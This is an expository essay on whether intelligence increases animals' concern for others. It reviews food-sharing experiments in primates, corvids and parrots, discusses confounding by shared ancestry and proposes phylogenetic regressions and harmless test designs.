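Cats and foxes show that an animal does not need a large brain to delay a kill, or to kill when it has no use for the meat. The larger-brained animals differ mainly in how inventive they are and how well they cooperate. Joker was the first capuchin seen abducting a baby howler. Around Vancouver Island, adult male killer whales sometimes seemed to wait beneath a seal to stop it escaping while females and younger whales struck it. Habits can also spread by copying, as the abductions probably did.

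This is what the neutral view of intelligence predicts. If intelligence widened concern, clever animals should toy with prey less often than cats do, or stop when the prey shows distress. No study has compared how often different species release and recapture the animals they catch, so the first prediction remains untested. Contrary to the second, the killer whales at Punta Norte kept recapturing pups that must have been struggling to get away. These cases also count against the caregiving view, because many of the victims were infants.

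But there is little sign that the animals enjoy their victims' suffering. Killer whales have repeatedly dived to fetch a dead porpoise, and chimpanzees carry carcasses around as toys, even though dead animals can't suffer. Deliberate cruelty would also require perspective-taking. Killer whales and chimpanzees may be capable of that, but nothing they do in these reports depends on it.

Frightened prey usually struggles, so it is hard to tell whether a cat playing with it is interested in its suffering or its movement. Researchers could test this without hurting any animals by giving cats a motorised toy mouse that always moved in the same way but only sometimes played recorded distress calls. If the calls made no difference, movement would be enough to explain the cats' behaviour. If cats gave up sooner when they heard the calls, but not when they heard other sounds of the same pitch and loudness,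 that would be some evidence that distress discourages them. If they played for longer, the result would be harder to interpret, since a squeak may excite a cat just because it sounds like food.

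## Does concern rise with intelligence across species?

A rat that frees its cagemate and a chimpanzee that kills a monkey are in such different situations that comparing them cannot show which species cares more. A fair comparison would give many species the same chance to help. The closest researchers have come is a food-sharing task used with 15 primate species, and later with crows and parrots. It measures help for an animal's own species, so it tests only indirectly whether more intelligent animals show more concern for other species.

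### One task for 15 primates

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested 24 groups of primates, including lemurs, monkeys, chimpanzees and kindergarten children. They kept each group together instead of picking pairs that got on well.

The apparatus was a board on sloping rails outside the cage. An animal could pull the board up to the wire by a handle, but the board slid away when the animal let go. During training, the food was close enough to the handle that an animal could pull with one hand and eat with the other. In the test, the food was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so the animal that pulled could not get any, and another animal could eat only while the first held the handle.

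Each group had five test sessions of 70 trials, alternating with five control sessions. In the control sessions the experimenter touched the empty bowl with a stick, which showed whether the animals pulled just to play with the board. Scores came from the last two test sessions, by which time the animals had had hundreds of chances to learn that pulling brought them nothing. A species' score was the percentage of those sessions' trials in which food reached another animal, counting only donors that pulled significantly more often in the test than in the control.

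A monkey might still pull because it cannot resist the sight of food. The researchers therefore ran further sessions, with the food out of every animal's reach, for groups that delivered food in more than 40 per cent of trials. An animal that pulled to feed others should gradually have stopped. Marmosets and tamarins, which are small-brained monkeys, passed these controls.

Lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last regular session. Lion-tailed macaques delivered none in their last two.

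### Infant care predicted giving better than brain size

Burkart and colleagues compared several explanations using AICc, a score that falls as a statistical model fits the data better and rises as terms are added, so lower is better. The best model had allomaternal care as its only factor. The table shows how much higher the other single-factor models scored.

| Factor in the model | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
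|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance around food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that often split and rejoin | 23.8 | 29.4 |

A gap of *d* means that the data support the better model e^(*d*/2) times as strongly as the other. For brain size without humans, that is about 21,000 times. This figure is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the 14 non-human species are nearly independent pieces of evidence.

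When brain size was the only factor in the model, species with larger brains gave slightly less. This effect was no longer significant once the model included allomaternal care. The most generous monkeys happen to have small brains, but these results give no reason to think that a large brain makes a primate more or less generous. The children gave about as much as the other primates' results would predict from the amount of allomaternal care in humans.

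The task may favour species that already hand out food. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive marmosets may give away up to 80 per cent of what they obtain in food-sharing tests, and that adults call the young over to collect it. Pulling a board to give others food is similar to what they already do. Burkart and colleagues also set out to measure unsolicited giving, not responses to distress, so a chimpanzee that never hands out grapes might still comfort a companion that has lost a fight.

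Even among marmosets, more shared care of young does not always lead to more giving. In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, Burkart (2015) found that marmoset groups with more female helpers gave less food. Female helpers may have more mixed motives than males when caring for another female's young.

*Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) notes that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group, so a species' score might reflect the habits of a few individuals.

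### Apes differ from group to group

Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave the task to 13 bonobos in a Belgian zoo and found little sign of the species' reputed generosity. The bonobos pulled the handle in 29 per cent of trials, but usually let go before another could take the grape. They delivered only eight grapes in 350 trials, all from an adolescent female and two juvenile males. The chimpanzees in the 2014 study delivered food in 12 per cent of trials.

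In a second task, each bonobo chose between a tray that fed only itself and one that also fed a companion. The bonobos chose the tray that fed both 53 per cent of the time when a companion could reach the food and 49 per cent when it could not, a difference that could easily be chance. They gave up no food by feeding a companion, so this looks more like indifference than greed.

Each species was represented by one group, so bonobos in general may not give less than chimpanzees. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) show how much groups can differ in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*. At a sanctuary in Zambia, they installed a button that released fruit juice from a fountain about five metres away. The juice ran only while a chimpanzee held the button down, so the one pressing could not drink.

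The team analysed the 29 chimpanzees that pressed the button at least three times. These chimpanzees pressed more often when companions could drink the juice than when it ran from a fountain outside the enclosure. This is better evidence of generosity than the grape task provided, but after about a third of the presses, the chimpanzee that had pressed headed for the fountain. Some may have pressed in the hope of leftovers, which would also have given them less reason to press when the fountain was out of reach.

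Chimpanzees in one group gave juice significantly more often than those in the other two. Chimpanzees in the least tolerant group, who were less willing to eat side by side, favoured relatives more than those in the one other group where the team could test this. With only three groups, it is hard to know whether tolerance caused these differences, but differences in intelligence are unlikely to explain them.

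Scientists still disagree about whether chimpanzees mean to help in such experiments. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (2016), some chimpanzees could release a box of food to a partner, while for others the same action kept the partner from getting food. The researchers found no evidence that the animals intended to help. In 2018, Warneken, who had run the earlier experiments with sticks and chains, replied with two colleagues that chimpanzee helping is real.

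### Crows and their relatives

Marmosets and tamarins belong to one family, and *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out that, apart from humans, they were the only cooperative breeders in the primate study. A cooperative breeder is a species in which helpers regularly assist the parents. The crow family offers a better test because about 40 per cent of its species breed cooperatively, and these species belong to several of its branches.

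In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020), Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the task for 72 birds of eight species. A bird that landed on one perch tipped a seesaw, which brought food within reach of another perch. If the bird left to get the food, the seesaw tipped back. The table gives the share of food delivered by birds that passed the controls, with two figures where the team tested two groups.

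| Species | Cooperative breeder | Nests in colonies | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Yes | 98% and 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | No | 57% |
| Jackdaw | No | Yes | 33% |
| Common raven | No | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | Yes | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | No | 70% and 0% |
| Siberian jay | No | No | 0% and 0% |

Cooperative breeders landed on the giving perch more often. When Horn and colleagues analysed the sexes separately, cooperative breeding predicted how often females landed, and nesting in colonies predicted how often males did. The result for males held up whichever species the team left out, but the result for females usually did not. The result for females is also odd because most helpers in many of these species are male in the wild.

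Some of the low scores may have little to do with generosity. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, and the Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild. The group of New Caledonian crows that delivered nothing had only two birds.

The birds' generosity also depended on the task. In *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, Horn, Zewald and colleagues (2021) gave the two most helpful species tokens that only a companion could exchange for food, and the birds passed on very few. Massen, Lambert and colleagues (2015) had already found that ravens generally kept their tokens too, in *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*. Landing on a perch may be easier for the birds to understand than giving away a token.

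### Parrots that change places

Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern ran a similar token experiment with two parrot species in 2020. African greys gave tokens to a partner that could exchange them for food, but blue-headed macaws did not. The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need* says the greys recognised when the other bird was in need.

In the Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food*, von Bayern suggests that parrots cooperate so well because they stay with one mate for life, and it matters little which of the two gets the better reward. But blue-headed macaws also form long-term pairs, so this does not explain why only the African greys helped.

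Five years later, Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) found the reverse order when they gave four parrot species the seesaw task in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*. In the last two test sessions, the macaws delivered food in 94 per cent of trials and the greys in 25 per cent. Galahs, which are Australian cockatoos, reached 78 per cent, and eclectus parrots, the only cooperative breeders of the four, reached 98 per cent.

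The greys had delivered food in 85 and 93 per cent of trials in their first two sessions, and they returned to 82.5 per cent when the team repeated the test after a break. Their low score therefore reflects particular sessions more than the species. They were also the least tolerant of the four species around food, so a dominant bird may have kept others away from the receiving perch.

The eclectus parrots' high score is doubtful as well. Only five were tested, and two had apparently learned that stepping on the perch made the next trial in which they could feed themselves come sooner. Without these two, the species delivered food in 49 per cent of trials over all five sessions. Of the 32 parrots tested, only six landed significantly more often in the test than in both control conditions. One small group per species is too little evidence for Brucks and colleagues' suggestion that most parrot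 species are genuinely prosocial.

### What differences between equally clever species show

Ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the cylinder task, and Horn and colleagues see no reason to think the less generous species in their sample are less intelligent. Yet carrion crows delivered more than three times as much food as large-billed crows. The two parrot species tested with tokens are also hard to rank by intelligence, and their order in generosity reversed when the task changed.

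These comparisons show that something other than intelligence affects how much animals give, but they don't rule out an effect of intelligence. Two people of the same height can differ greatly in weight, yet taller people still tend to weigh more. To learn whether intelligence matters, researchers also need to compare species that differ in intelligence but live and raise their young in similar ways.

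The primate study comes closer to this because its statistical models controlled for shared infant care when testing the effect of brain size. Brain size had no detectable effect, but with only 14 non-human species, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

### Ants and a wild boar

Some animals with far smaller brains than a chimpanzee's help companions in ways that take more effort than pulling a board. Besides the ants that free nestmates from nylon snares, *Observation of rescue behaviour in wild boar (Sus scrofa)* (Masilkova, Ježek and colleagues, 2021) lists ants that pull nestmates away from predatory antlion larvae and others that clear spider silk from trapped nestmates. It also lists Seychelles warblers that pick sticky seeds out of one another's feathers and grey mouse lemurs that attacked a snake holding a member of their group.

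Masilkova and colleagues add a case of their own. One night in January 2020, two young wild boar shut themselves in a cage trap baited with corn. About two hours later a group of at least eight boar arrived, including an adult female. An automatic camera showed her with raised bristles, apparently charging at a log that held the front door shut. Within 13 minutes of the group's arrival the log was off and the door slightly open. One of the young boar left with the group, and by morning the cage was empty.

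The group left corn behind in the trap, so hunger is a poor explanation. But the camera took a picture only every two minutes, and others in the group had also shown interest in the log. Raised bristles can signal threat as well as alarm, so the female might have been attacking the trap. She may also have been the young boars' mother. Even if she meant to free them, the case is little evidence about unintelligent animals, since pigs are good at solving problems.

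Nearly all the rescuers on the list helped their own kind. Dogs are an exception. In experiments, they have opened a door to free their distressed owners from a box. A dog usually knows its owner well, so this may reflect friendship more than concern for other species in general.

### Why related species are not separate evidence

Species that share an ancestor may not be separate pieces of evidence that intelligence brings concern. Suppose a researcher finds that ten dolphin species all help injured seals and ten mouse species never do. If the dolphins all inherited both their large brains and their helpfulness from one ancestor, the two traits evolved together only once. Any other trait they inherited from that ancestor, such as living in groups, would then predict helping just as well.

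The invented example below shows how this can create a correlation. Four species belong to one family and four to another.

| Species | Family | Intelligence score | Times it helped per 100 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 40 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 40 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| G | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| H | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Across all eight species, the correlation between intelligence and helping is 0.83. If the species were independent, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in 90. But within each family, the more intelligent species help exactly as often as the less intelligent ones, so the estimated effect of intelligence is zero in a regression that includes a term for family. The correlation therefore reflects a single difference between two families, which might be due to intelligence, diet, infant care or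 anything else that distinguishes them.

The same difficulty affects the primate study. Marmosets, tamarins and lion tamarins probably inherited cooperative breeding from a common ancestor. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* notes that their family also has the highest reproductive output of any primates, so fast breeding might also have predicted giving. Burkart and colleagues partly avoid the problem by scoring how much allomaternal care each species provides instead of sorting them into two classes, so differences among the other primates also count.

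### A regression that allows for shared ancestry

To separate the possible causes, researchers could fit an equation like this one, with one line of data for each species:

*concern* = *a* + *b*₁ × *intelligence* + *b*₂ × *infant care* + *b*₃ × *diet* + *b*₄ × *body size* + *s* + *e*

Concern is the rate at which a species helps others in need. Ideally, intelligence would be measured by behavioural tests, infant care by how much help mothers receive, and diet by the share of food that is live prey. Body size matters because large animals can often help at less risk to themselves. Each *b* is the estimated effect of one factor with the others held constant.

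The term *s* stands for whatever else a species has inherited, and *e* for variation unrelated to ancestry. Under the model, *s* tends to be more similar in closer relatives. If the whole family tree goes back 60 million years and two species separated 15 million years ago, they share 45 million years of history, or 75 per cent, so the expected correlation between their *s* values is 0.75. For two species that separated at the base of the tree, it is zero.

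Lambda measures how much ancestry matters. In this model, it is the variance of *s* divided by the combined variance of *s* and *e*. When lambda is zero, closely related species are no more alike than distantly related ones once the listed factors are taken into account, and the equation becomes an ordinary regression.

Burkart and colleagues found that lambda was low or zero in most of their analyses, and Horn and colleagues estimated it at 0.035 for the crow family. This is somewhat reassuring, but 15 primate species or eight bird species are too few to measure lambda well. A low lambda also doesn't help when a trait evolved only once, because anything else that evolved at the same time could be the cause.

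If intelligence widens concern, *b*₁ should be positive. The caregiving view predicts a positive *b*₂ and a *b*₁ near zero. The neutral view predicts that intelligence will matter only when helping is difficult, so researchers should test whether its effect is larger on harder tasks.

An equation with this many terms needs data from dozens of species across many branches of the family tree. Some factors are also hard to study within a single group of animals. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* points out that cooperative hunting is too rare in primates to test its effect by studying primates alone. Only two of the non-human species in the 2014 sample hunt cooperatively.

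### Counting chances to help another species

Every species comparison described above measured help given to members of the same species, which may not predict how a species treats other animals. A marmoset that feeds its family may ignore an injured bird, for example. In the parrot study, eclectus parrots and galahs shared an aviary, which offered an unusual chance to measure help between species, but the analysis covered only deliveries between birds of the same species.

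To test the hypothesis directly, a dataset would have to record every opportunity to help an animal of another species, including those that the potential helper ignored. Each entry would need several details:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the animal could see, hear or smell the one in need | An animal cannot respond to distress it has not noticed |
| Whether it could have helped, and at what risk | Inability and fear can look like indifference |
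| The age and species of the one in need, and whether the two had met before | Parental care or friendship might explain the help |
| Any food, predator or rival nearby | The animal may have had another motive |
| What it did, including harm and failed attempts | A count of rescues alone would hide cruelty and indifference |
| Which individual and group it belonged to | One unusual animal could otherwise stand for its whole species |

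Researchers could score the acts using Kopp and colleagues' definition of prosocial behaviour. That definition excludes failed attempts, so researchers could record those in a separate column.

Researchers could record the missing cases in humpback whales, for example, by fitting the whales with tags that record sound and movement. They could then log every killer whale attack that a tagged whale could hear, even if the humpback kept feeding.

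A lack of help means more when a species has had more opportunities to help. If a species never helps in *n* independent opportunities, its true rate of helping could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit is about 10 per cent after 30 opportunities and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

Natural opportunities will always differ between species, so an experiment would also be useful. An animal could press a lever to stop a recording of another species in distress, or escape the sound by walking into a quiet room. The control condition would use an equally loud and unpleasant noise. If the animal stayed to switch off the distress calls but walked away from the noise, relief from an unpleasant sound would not easily explain the difference. The task requires little understanding and harms no victim, and researchers could adapt it for rats, dogs, parrots and apes.

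The choice of species matters as much as the task. Researchers could pick ten pairs of close relatives in which one species does clearly better on intelligence tests but both raise their young in similar ways. If no two pairs overlapped on the family tree, each would be a separate comparison. If intelligence made no difference, the cleverer species would show more concern in at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1 per cent of the time.
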